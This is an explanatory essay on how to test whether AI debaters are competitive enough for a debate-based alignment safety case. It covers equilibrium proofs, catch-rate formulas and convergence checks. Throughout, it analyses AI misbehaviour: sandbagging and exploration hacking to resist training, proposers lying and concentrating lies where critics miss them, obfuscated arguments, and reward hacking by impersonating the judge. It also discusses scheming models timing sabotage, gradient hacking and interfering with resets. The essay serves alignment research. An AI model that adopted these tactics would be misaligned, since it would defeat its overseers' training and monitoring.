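# How to test whether AI debaters are competitive enough for a debate-based safety case

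## What a debate-based safety case needs from its debaters

Debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot reliably answer, or even check, on their own. Two AI models argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The proposer defends an answer, and the critic looks for flaws in it. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, and this verdict determines the reward used to train both models. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described the original game, in which both debaters state an answer; many later protocols split the roles into proposer and critic. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that, in such a game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

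*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI agent that carries out a project in quantitative social science. Suppose the agent computes several hundred subgroup averages, finds one striking difference by chance, and writes the paper as though it had planned that comparison from the start. Because the prose is clean and the code runs, a human reviewer with an afternoon to spare would probably pass it. The critic only has to point to the file that holds the other comparisons, which the reviewer can open and count in a minute. Training discourages the trick only if the critic catches it, because a proposer that isn't caught wins the debate and is rewarded.

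Irving and colleagues compare debate with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a professional's move was good but can count the score at the end, and the result is evidence about the move if both players were strong. A win over a weak opponent provides very little evidence, so a developer who wants to rely on debate has to show that both debaters are strong.

### The safety case and its four claims

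A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated deployment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines what one might look like for a model trained by debate. All four authors were at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. They call it a sketch because many of its details depend on research that nobody has done yet, and they do not think a strong argument is possible with current techniques.

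The sketch uses a notation called "claims, arguments, evidence". It starts with one main claim about the system. Arguments break that claim into smaller ones, or replace it with one that is easier to support, until every branch ends in evidence such as a proof or a test result. A defeater is a possibility that, if true, would undermine a claim or its evidence, and the case has to explain why it is not a concern. For example, a developer might support the claim that the critic catches hidden errors with evidence that it caught 95 of 100 errors that testers had planted. A defeater would be that the planted errors are easier to spot than the ones a proposer would choose to hide.

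Buhl and colleagues consider a narrow deployment, in which an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model internally for AI research. One copy answers developers' questions and cannot run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a research question, and it works for a fixed period (for example, 12 hours on a task that would take humans one to two weeks) and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. Questions that depend on value judgements are out of scope. The threat that Buhl and colleagues examine in detail is research sabotage, such as a paper with faked data or a misleading experiment. They argue that the setting is low-stakes, meaning that a few bad outputs can do only a little damage.

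Four claims then carry the case:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game. In plain words, the debaters have learned to play well.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps that share, the error rate, below a limit ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

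Claim 2 applies only to debaters at equilibrium. If the debaters have not reached one, even a flawless proof of the claim does not apply to the company's actual model, and the limit ε is no longer justified. In its research agenda, UK AISI calls this type of argument an asymptotic guarantee. It combines a proof that a process with enough resources meets some specification with separate evidence that the process converged. Theorists can supply the proof, but the developer has to supply the evidence that its particular model converged.

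### Taking the first claim apart

An equilibrium here is a property of policies. A policy is a model's whole way of behaving, across all debates, as its weights determine it. Write V(P, C) for the critic's average reward when a proposer with policy P meets a critic with policy C; since the game is zero-sum, the proposer's reward is −V(P, C). The pair (P, C) is an approximate global equilibrium if, for some small δ and every feasible alternative P′ or C′,

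V(P, C′) ≤ V(P, C) + δ and V(P′, C) ≥ V(P, C) − δ.

In an approximate global equilibrium, neither debater could gain more than δ by switching to any other policy. In a local equilibrium, this need only hold for policies close to the current ones, which gradual training can reach in small steps. Buhl and colleagues therefore split their first claim into three parts: efficient policies that form an approximate global equilibrium must exist, training must have reached a local equilibrium, and that local equilibrium must be approximately global.

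The evidence for the existence subclaim would be a mathematical proof that holds for debaters with realistic computing power. The main obstacle is the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest proposer splits an easy question into hard subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater can find which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by changing the critic's job. The critic assigns a probability to each subclaim, and the proposer must then show where a probability is wrong and in which direction. If neither side can locate the flaw, the critic wins. The protocol requires stability, meaning that the truth of the original claim must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. It rejects true claims that have no stable argument, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

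Buhl and colleagues built their sketch on this protocol before its proof was public. Three of the authors later found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint of the proof, and the July 2026 version has the corrected definition of stability. Reviewers may want to remember this when a safety case cites a theorem as its most solid evidence.

The repaired guarantee is also fairly weak. It describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. For any given proposer, there is a computationally feasible critic that wins on average, but the proof constructs that critic by playing the fixed proposer repeatedly against itself, so a different proposer requires a different critic. A critic that tests as adequate against one proposer may therefore be inadequate against another.

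Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol removes that dependence. The proposer breaks a claim into subclaims and states which are true. The critic can object that the breakdown is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the proposer loses. Otherwise the critic draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities from a linear program, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human judges the last one. Suppose a claim counts as true when most of the relevant published papers support it, and the proposer asserts that two thirds do. If the claim is false, the proposer must have lied about at least one sixth of all the papers, so a random draw from the supposed two thirds picks one of those papers with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. If the proposer asserts that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a false statement about one paper could flip the result, so the critic can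 reject the argument as too sensitive.

The number ρ measures sensitivity and is 4 in the two-thirds case. Over d levels of recursion, the critic catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64 for a single debate, and just under 300 repetitions bring the chance of missing the false answer below 1%. An exhaustive check with 99 subclaims at each step would take about 970,000 judgements. Honesty is now a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does, and the critic never has to know which subclaim is false. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same problems if it treats human judgement as a black box.

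So the existence subclaim is better supported than it was in 2025. It still assumes a proposer that can solve every subproblem and find an argument of low sensitivity. The theorem also assumes a critic that follows a prescribed procedure, whereas a real critic is a language model whose behavior depends on what its training happened to reward. Li and colleagues write that dominant strategies are much easier to train in practice, but they assert this in passing.

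The sketch cites diminishing returns from further training, and outputs that look at least roughly reasonable, as evidence that training has converged to a local equilibrium. Both kinds of evidence are easy to obtain, but they would also appear if the debaters had stopped trying new things.

**From local to global.** Evidence is lacking for this subclaim. Buhl and colleagues break it into three statements: that ordinary training could find the global equilibrium in a realistic amount of time, that the main way to miss it is exploration hacking (a model avoiding strategies that would earn reward, so that training never reinforces them), and that exploration hacking has not happened. The table lists these alongside the two easier subclaims.

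| What the developer must show | Evidence in the sketch | Its standing |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient equilibrium policies exist | A proof for the chosen protocol | Forthcoming in 2025; since published, with conditions |
| Training reached a local equilibrium | Diminishing returns; outputs look roughly reasonable | Obtainable |
| Training could find the global equilibrium | Fast algorithms for small "tabular" games | Weak, by the authors' own account |
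| Exploration hacking is the main way to miss it | None | Box left blank; "mostly a hunch" |
| No exploration hacking has occurred | An exploration guarantee | Nobody knows how to get a robust one |

Debate in natural language is not a tabular game, meaning one whose situations and moves fit in a finite list. The tractability statement also has a defeater, because if a model knows something through experience with many examples, turning that knowledge into a step-by-step argument might take an enormous argument tree. The hunch has two more defeaters. Training may get stuck in a poor local optimum, and the authors admit they have no good evidence on this. The model may also use knowledge of how its own updates work to manipulate the training process (gradient hacking), which the authors set aside by assuming that the system is not extremely superhuman.

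An exploration guarantee would be evidence that a trained model is not missing substantial reward from strategies it never tried. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of such a guarantee a major gap and list six early ideas for getting one. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, given shortly before the sketch appeared, Pfau (2025) hoped for training algorithms that come with evidence against exploration hacking, but judged the field "pretty far from such results".

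### Competitiveness, and three ways to fall short

Competitiveness is how close a debater comes to playing as well as its underlying model could be made to play in that role. If both debaters are highly competitive against each other, neither could gain much by switching strategies, which is what an approximate global equilibrium requires. A developer can therefore assess the first claim one debater at a time, by asking whether any other debater made from the same model would do better.

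Debaters can fall short because of how reinforcement learning works. The model produces several attempts at a task, a judge or a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely in future. Nobody shows the model the right move, so training can't strengthen that move unless the model happens to try it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case for GRPO, a common algorithm that compares a group of attempts at the same prompt. If all the attempts are identical, they get the same score, and the model learns nothing from the reward.

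A critic that misses the several hundred subgroup comparisons may *lack the ability* to find them. It could be playing as well as its model can and still fall short of the level the safety case requires. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. In three pairs, debate gave better verdicts than one-sided advocacy by the proposer. In the other two, it gave no benefit, and the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The authors acknowledge that five pairs is a small sample. They also trained none of the critics, so the result doesn't show whether a critic lacked the ability or had ability that nobody had elicited.

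A debater may also have the ability it needs, but training may fail to bring it out. The clearest example is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a single model to play both proposer and critic on mathematics problems before a weaker judge. The critic's reward levelled off early. To find out why, they trained critics separately, with access to the correct answers. A critic trained only to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth made slow progress. They suspect that the cause was a judge that was hard to persuade or noisy feedback. Nothing in their account suggests that the critic was holding back, which gives some reason to doubt the hunch that exploration hacking is the main danger. On present evidence, ordinary training failure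 looks at least as pressing.

Finally, the model may *withhold* what it can do. Sandbagging is deliberate performance below one's ability. Exploration hacking is sandbagging aimed at reinforcement learning. For example, the critic notices the comparisons in the file but never mentions them in any training debate, so no update makes it more likely to mention them. Jang and colleagues define the term more broadly, as any strategic change to exploration meant to influence the outcome of training, and they include models that score well while avoiding the behaviour the developer wanted. Their formal definition requires that the model almost never produces the target behaviour on some share of the training questions but has the latent ability to do so, which a similar prompt or a small change to the weights might reveal. This latent ability distinguishes withholding from inability. They built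 models that underperform on purpose and found that these could resist reinforcement learning meant to restore the hidden skill. They list debate-based safety cases among the arguments that such behaviour could undermine.

The three cases look alike from outside because in each one the critic doesn't mention the subgroups and its reward curve is flat. Missing ability calls for a stronger model, while unused ability calls for better training. Both remedies might fail on a model that withholds, because more of the same training gives it more opportunities to avoid the move.

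### What a weak critic spoils

First, a poor critic can make the training reward unreliable. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic as a baseline, it soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and accuracy fell while reward rose. With a critic that trained alongside the proposer, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline, and then held. But preliminary runs with frozen critics, which did not learn during training, gave results similar to the baseline or worse, so a critic that cannot keep up with the proposer may be no better than having none.

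Weak debaters do damage mainly by letting the judge accept more wrong answers. When debate helped in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, it did so mainly by cutting the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They note that accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake in training because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. When the critic had no advantage, its presence also seems to have done some harm, because judges checked the work much less often once they had a critic's opinion.

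The safety case relies on the same critic again during deployment. In the deployment that Buhl and colleagues describe, debate also scores the agent's work for the continued training behind claim 3, and a version of the model debates each finished paper several times before anyone uses it. Repeating the debate removes bad luck but not a blind spot that every run shares. The 1-in-64 chance from the example above grows with repetition only if the critic draws subclaims as the protocol prescribes. If the critic always avoids a subclaim, the chance is zero in every run. In the sketch, one model also plays both roles during training, so a model with something to hide as proposer would also decide, as critic, whether to expose it. UK AISI raises a related problem with the error rate, which is that learning theory treats the remaining failures as random, whereas a sufficiently advanced model might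 choose where they occur.

A weak proposer is less dangerous but still a problem. It gives the critic only easy targets to practise on, and it may lose debates because it cannot defend correct answers.

Grading the answers would show whether debate led to true ones, but open-ended research has no answer key. If it had one, the developer could train on it directly and skip the debate. Kenton and colleagues could grade answers because they chose mathematics, where a key exists, and in their main experiments they used the key only to measure results. Results from gradable tasks are limited evidence. UK AISI warns that alignment methods may work unusually well on tasks that humans can easily oversee, which would hide how those methods fail. A model that withholds could also behave well on exactly the questions it expects people to check.

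Testers can observe reward on any question that a judge can decide, even when nobody knows the right answer, as in a debate about whether a research paper is correct. This is why Buhl and colleagues prefer looking for an exploration guarantee, which only requires checking whether the model is giving up substantial reward, to looking directly for scheming, which is hard even to define. But the check is useful only if the judge rewards the right things. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues without a word limit, the critic was a very strong player as measured by reward, but it won almost every debate by writing at great length, because the judge favored long critiques.

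## Deciding how competitive the debaters must be

To set a useful pass mark, a developer decides before running any test how much harm the deployment can tolerate, what error rate would keep harm within that limit, and how well the debaters must perform to achieve that error rate. A developer who picks the pass mark after seeing the results can defend almost any result. Suppose the critic catches 60% of the errors planted in a set of research papers. That may be better than the judge working alone, last month's critic or a tired human reviewer, but none of these comparisons shows that the system is honest often enough to be safe.

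The table lists five candidates.

| Pass mark | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| The critic beats the judge | The critic tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does alone |
| Honesty pays on average | Over the whole test set, honest answers earn the proposer more than false ones |
| Honesty pays on every class of question | The same holds within each kind of question, including rare kinds |
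| Approximate equilibrium | Neither debater could gain more than δ by any feasible change of policy |
| Parity with the best obtainable opponent | No debater that testers managed to build from the same model does better by more than δ |

### A critic that beats the judge

This candidate takes the fewest resources to check, and Elasky and colleagues recommend it as an audit before deployment. They tested three of their five pairings on 976 competitive-programming problems and the other two on 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The critic was a second copy of the proposer and could agree with it. In the baseline, the proposer argued alone.

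The score was macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for correct answers with the F1 for incorrect ones, so a judge that accepts every answer scores badly. The last column below gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself, with the figure for no critic listed before the figure with one.

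| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings that gained, the critic was clearly better than the judge at sorting right answers from wrong ones, and judges who saw the critic ended up within 3 points of the critic's score. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. All five debater models were better at checking a solution than at producing one, so a developer who relied only on that more obvious predictor would have wrongly expected debate to help in every pairing.

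With so few pairings, the rule is only a hypothesis. The critic's advantage and the judge's habit of checking disappeared in the same two pairings, so we can't tell which matters more. The pairings that gained also had the most capable models. The two pairings that showed no gain could still have one of up to about 3 to 5 points, which the experiment was too small to detect reliably. The size of the effect also depends on the prompt. With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

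Even if the rule holds up, it makes a poor pass mark for a safety case because it depends on the judge. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model, the gain from debate shrank to 3.3 points. This was because the judge's score without a critic rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while its score with debate barely changed (0.833 to 0.837). So a critic can come closer to failing this test while the verdicts stay just as accurate, and it can pass easily because the judge is weak. The proposers were also untrained, so their wrong answers were presumably ordinary mistakes. Training a proposer to win would reward it for finding the errors that this particular critic misses.

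### What a lie costs the proposer

The safety case must establish whether debaters get more reward for lying than for being honest and, if not, how much less they get. A model that simplifies the problem in several ways gives a usable answer.

Give the proposer 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Let h be the probability that an honest answer wins and d the probability that the critic exposes a false one, so that a false answer wins with probability 1 − d. Replacing an honest answer with a false one then costs the proposer

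h − (1 − d) = h + d − 1

in expected reward. Call this the margin. If the proposer lies on a share λ of questions, its average reward is h − λ(h + d − 1), whereas it would earn h by never lying. So if the proposer is within δ of its best possible reward, and every lie costs at least the margin,

λ ≤ δ/(h + d − 1).

When h = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, honest answers win nine times out of ten and the proposer's win rate is within one percentage point of its best. If the critic exposes 60% of false answers, the margin is 0.5 and the proposer lies at most 2% of the time. If the critic exposes only 20%, the margin is 0.1 and the limit rises to 10%.

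| Critic's catch rate d | Margin (h = 0.9) | Limit on lying, δ = 0.01 | Limit on lying, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.10 or less | zero or negative | none | none |

When the critic's catch rate is below 0.1, lying is the proposer's better strategy, so a more competitive proposer will be more dishonest. Good play by the proposer is evidence of honesty only if the critic is good enough to make honesty the better strategy. A developer therefore can't set the two debaters' pass marks separately.

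Rearranging the formula gives the catch rate needed for a chosen error rate ε: d ≥ 1 − h + δ/ε. For an error rate of 1% with the same h and δ, the critic would have to catch 110% of lies, which is impossible. Even a perfect critic produces a margin of only h, so δ must be at most 0.009 for any critic to be good enough. Reducing δ to 0.005 lowers the required catch rate to 60%. Roughly competitive debaters are therefore not much use if the safety case needs a low error rate.

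The honest win rate, h, matters as much as the catch rate, d. If a critic objects to every answer and the judge always believes it, d is 1, h is 0 and the margin is zero. If testers plant only false answers, that critic will get a perfect score.

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that the proposer has an honest, correct answer available on every question, so it covers lies but not sincere mistakes, and ε in the safety case has to cover both. It also treats d as a single number, even though the critic may catch some lies more often than others and the proposer chooses which lie to tell. Suppose there are ten ways to fake a result, and the critic catches nine of them 95% of the time and the tenth 5% of the time. The average catch rate is 86%, but a proposer that has learned to win will use the tenth, so d should be 0.05 in the formula.

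### What an average can hide

The same thing can happen across questions. If the critic exposes 99% of false answers on 95% of questions but only 5% of false answers on the rest, its average catch rate is about 0.94. With h = 0.9, the average margin is 0.84, and the formula with δ = 0.01 gives a limit of 1.2% on lying. But on the remaining 5% of questions, the margin is 0.9 + 0.05 − 1 = −0.05, so a debater does better by lying.

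A proposer that is honest on the easy questions and lies on all of the hard ones has an error rate of 5%, four times the supposed limit. It also gets slightly more reward than an honest proposer (0.9025 against 0.9). Training would therefore push towards this behaviour, and no test of whether the proposer is maximising its reward would detect a problem. The condition that every lie reduces the proposer's reward by at least the margin has failed, which can't be seen from an average.

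So honesty has to score better than lying on every class of question, which rules out the average margin as a pass mark. Even if the margin is positive everywhere, a proposer can concentrate its lies in one class, because the tolerance δ is also an average. Suppose the margin is 0.5 on every question and δ is 0.01. Overall, the proposer lies at most 2% of the time. But if it lies only within a class that makes up 5% of questions, it can lie on 40% of that class (0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01). The overall figure of 2% would be little reassurance if that class were research on how to monitor the company's own models. A developer who cares about a particular class needs a separate δ for it, with enough debates from that class to measure both the margin and δ.

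Choosing the classes is a judgement, and I expect reviewers to spend much of their time on it. The split that matters is between flaws the critic can detect and flaws it can't, rather than the more obvious split by subject area. The proposer may be better than the testers at predicting which flaws the critic will miss.

### Equilibrium and parity

Testers will never plant every kind of lie that a proposer might come up with. Approximate equilibrium is attractive because it replaces the catch rate of the actual critic, which they would have to measure on every lie, with the catch rate of the best feasible critic, which theory might supply. Write d* for that best rate. If the proposer is within δ of its best reward and the critic is within δ of its own, then, with the same simplifications as before, the share of lies is at most

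2δ/(h + d* − 1).

With h = 0.9, d* = 0.6 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 4%. It is twice the earlier figure because the critic's slack now counts in addition to the proposer's.

If only 1% of answers are false, a critic that ignores every one of them loses at most 0.01 in average reward, so it still counts as competitive at δ = 0.01. Good play in ordinary debates is therefore weak evidence that the critic will catch rare false answers, and testers have to test it on far more false answers than it would normally see.

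The problem with averages also remains when the debaters reach equilibrium. If no feasible critic catches more than 5% of lies on the hard questions, the proposer can lie on every hard question while both debaters play as well as possible.

Nobody can search all feasible policies, so testers will measure parity by building the best opponents they can from the same model and checking whether any of them beats the trained debater by more than δ. Finding such an opponent refutes the claim of equilibrium, but failing to find one supports the claim only to the extent that the search was thorough. Parity also doesn't measure absolute strength. For example, the gpt-oss critic that did no better than its judge may still have been playing as well as gpt-oss can.

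A workable pass mark therefore needs both a value for δ from parity tests and a margin from tests on each class of question. A developer needs to report both to bound the error rate.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Even the best feasible critic will critique some arguments badly. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges, and dishonest debaters could often successfully defend a false answer with an obfuscated argument.

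In their strategy, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove anything, without needing to know which assumptions are false.

Barnes and Christiano's clearest example uses RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody is known to have factored it. A fast test shows that it is not prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of those claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. They doubt this exact trick would fool a judge, because the two sides' arguments look so different. In their physics examples, the honest and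 dishonest arguments were harder to tell apart. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one.

In the simple model, a critic that picks a step at random from a 1,000-step argument with one hidden flaw has a catch rate of 0.001. With h = 0.9, the margin is about −0.1. More training won't help, and a parity test won't detect the problem, because every other critic is just as unlikely to find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that such debates can be trusted only when the argument is small enough for a random search to find the flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

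*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument that a human could judge may be far too long for the model to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short. We therefore can't rely on asking the proposer to write out the whole argument.

### Rewarding the critic for calibrated doubt

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, deals with such arguments by asking the critic only for a sensible probability for each subclaim. The proposer then picks one subclaim to pursue and states whether the critic's probability is too high, too low or about right. It earns reward when it correctly predicts which way the critic's estimates shift from one round to the next. In the last round, human judgement replaces the critic's estimates.

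Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The critic gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the proposer picks is probably true, so the critic is off by only 0.1. If the proposer repeats this one level down, the critic is off by about 0.01. Since the reward is proportional to the critic's error, the proposer gains very little from obfuscation. Similarly, a code reviewer who can't find a bug can still see where bugs are likely and ask for tests there.

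The drawback is that a critic could also cheat, by misstating many probabilities slightly so that the conclusion changes a lot while each error incurs only a small penalty. The stability condition prevents this, but it also means that an honest proposer with no stable argument loses. On such questions h is low in the simple model, and training gives the proposer little incentive to answer truthfully. The protocol stays safe only if the developer notices that the proposer's reward is low and declines to use the answers.

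The main equilibrium theorem has the same form as the formula δ/(h + d − 1). With sensitivity ρ and m levels of recursion, an honest proposer can secure an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵐ⁺¹, which corresponds to the margin. In an equilibrium where the proposer commits first and both debaters are within ε/ρᵐ⁺¹ of their best play, the proposer answers correctly more than 1 − 5ε of the time.

With ρ = 4, three levels and ε = 0.01, the margin is 1/256. To guarantee 95% correct answers, the debaters must be within about 0.00004 of their best reward, in a game where the final round alone can be worth up to 1. The proposer must also be able to solve the subproblems, and its argument must be stable, with each condition failing on no more than one question in 25,600. The proof requires these conditions, and looser ones may be enough in practice, but no test of competitiveness described so far is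 nearly that precise.

The theorem does limit how much more computing power the critic needs than the proposer. The limit, counted in calls to a policy as strong as the proposer's, is proportional to

q · 2³ᑫ · n · m²/η²,

where q is the number of subclaims per step, n is the length of the question and η is the advantage that the proposer may keep. Halving η quadruples the limit, and each extra subclaim multiplies it by roughly eight, so the protocol needs short lists of subclaims. The result shows that a critic of this size exists. It does not provide a way to get one, because each step of the construction in the proof requires the true answers. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so all the remaining errors could fall in one class.

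When *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced the protocol, Barnes commented that the technical work impressed her but should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods.

The one attempt to train the protocol from end to end went badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, on questions about long reading passages. They trained the critic to match a stronger model's verdicts on each subclaim, and updated the proposer once for every five updates to the critic. They report that the debaters exploited weaknesses in the critic or settled into uninformative play, and they argue that scale alone does not explain this. Results from models this small are weak support for that claim, and the critic in their untrained baseline sometimes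 failed to output a valid probability. The experiment is better evidence that training can fail to find an honest equilibrium that exists than that larger models would fail in the same way.

### From an error rate to harm

The acceptable error rate depends on how many bad actions it takes to do damage. Buhl and colleagues call that number Z and compare it with the number of bad actions the system could take in a single run before the developers reset the datacentre.

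Suppose, for illustration, that a 12-hour run involves 200 actions and that sabotaging a paper takes 10 bad ones. At an error rate of 2%, the expected number of bad actions is 4, and if errors are independent, the chance of 10 or more is about 0.7%. At 10%, the expected number is 20 and the chance is over 99%. In the simple model, the error rate is 2% when the critic catches 60% of lies and 10% when it catches 20%. A developer who accepts a 0.7% risk per run could therefore set the pass mark in advance at δ of at most 0.01, h of at least 0.9 and d of at least 0.6 on every class of question.

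Those inputs are uncertain. Buhl and colleagues leave open what should count as an action inside the datacentre, and Z could fall during deployment if continued training makes the system more capable. The length of the deployment also matters because, in their continuous version of the argument, the damage from the remaining errors grows in proportion to the number of decisions. An error rate that is tolerable for a month may therefore be too high for a year.

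The calculation fails if the model chooses where to make its errors. Over 50 runs of 200 actions each, an error rate of 2% allows 200 bad actions, or 4 per run if they are spread evenly. A scheming model could instead behave perfectly in 49 runs and take all 200 bad actions in the last, with the same measured error rate. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about what each error does, but their calculation still requires that runs be isolated from one another. They reset the datacentre for this reason, and they list two ways isolation could still fail. The system might interfere with the reset, or copies of the same model might reason alike and so settle on the same plan without communicating, even one as simple as lying about one topic.

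Requiring each finished paper to pass several debates helps only against independent failures. If each debate has a 60% chance of exposing a false paper, five debates let through about 1% of false papers. If the proposer has found a flaw that each debate catches only 5% of the time, 77% of false papers with that flaw get through. The requirement can also reject many honest papers, since one that wins each debate with probability 0.9 passes all five only 59% of the time.

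For errors the AI chooses to make, the developer must set the pass mark per run, not per action. By the formula, δ must be smaller than the margin divided by 1,000 to rule out even one fully sabotaged run in 1,000. With a margin of 0.5, δ must be below 0.0005, or one debate in 2,000.

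## Checking whether debate training has converged

A developer who has just finished a training run already has some evidence about competitiveness in the logged rewards and the copies of the model (checkpoints) saved during training. They can read the learning curves, see whether more training still helps, repeat the run from other random seeds, and play earlier checkpoints against later ones. The runs by Kenton and colleagues are a good place to try these checks because they have an answer key, so we can see what a developer without one would have missed.

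### The Google DeepMind runs

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model with fixed weights. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

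The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic replied in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the fraction of votes that called the answer correct, and the critic's was the remainder. In the baseline, the judge saw the solution without a critique. Another variant let the proposer rebut the critique. To estimate a ceiling, the team also trained a proposer on verified rewards, which came from a program that compared its answers with the answer key.

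| Training reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 seeds | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge, with critic | 4 (three word limits and one other prompt) | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. That share is less certain than the accuracies because the ceiling comes from a single run. A ceiling one point higher or lower would change the share to 37% or 57%, respectively. The team estimates a probability of 0.9987 that debate has the higher peak accuracy, but warns that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the two-point gain less important than accuracy staying near its peak as training continued.

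### Reward and accuracy curves

Reward can rise because the proposer's answers get better or because the proposer gets better at fooling the judge. Suppose a proposer gives 1,000 answers, of which 750 are right. At first the judge accepts 720 of the right answers and 100 of the wrong ones. Later the proposer has learned to sound more authoritative, and the judge accepts 740 right answers and 220 wrong ones. Average reward has risen from 0.82 to 0.96, even though the number of right answers is still 750.

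Kenton and colleagues tracked this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)).

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the example, the share of correct verdicts falls only from 87% to 77%, but the coefficient falls from 0.63 to 0.24.

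In the baseline runs, the coefficient fell steadily while reward climbed. In the debate runs, it didn't fall until much later, and accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training. A developer working on open-ended research would see only the reward curve, which looked better in the baseline runs.

Measuring reward on held-out questions doesn't solve this. The gap between reward on training questions and held-out questions was much smaller when the reward came from an AI judge than when it came from the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question. If so, a trick that works on the judge in training will also work on held-out questions.

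In the baseline, the judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as its checking became more superficial. Developers could monitor response length as a warning sign without an answer key, although responses also got shorter in the team's experiments with a weaker judge, including those where debate helped.

### Whether more training still helps

Buhl and colleagues cite diminishing returns as evidence of a local equilibrium. Suppose reward rises by 4 points in one stretch of training, 2 in the next and 1 in the one after. If the gains keep halving, the remaining gains will total one point. That extrapolation works for a skill the model is already refining, but not for one it hasn't begun to learn.

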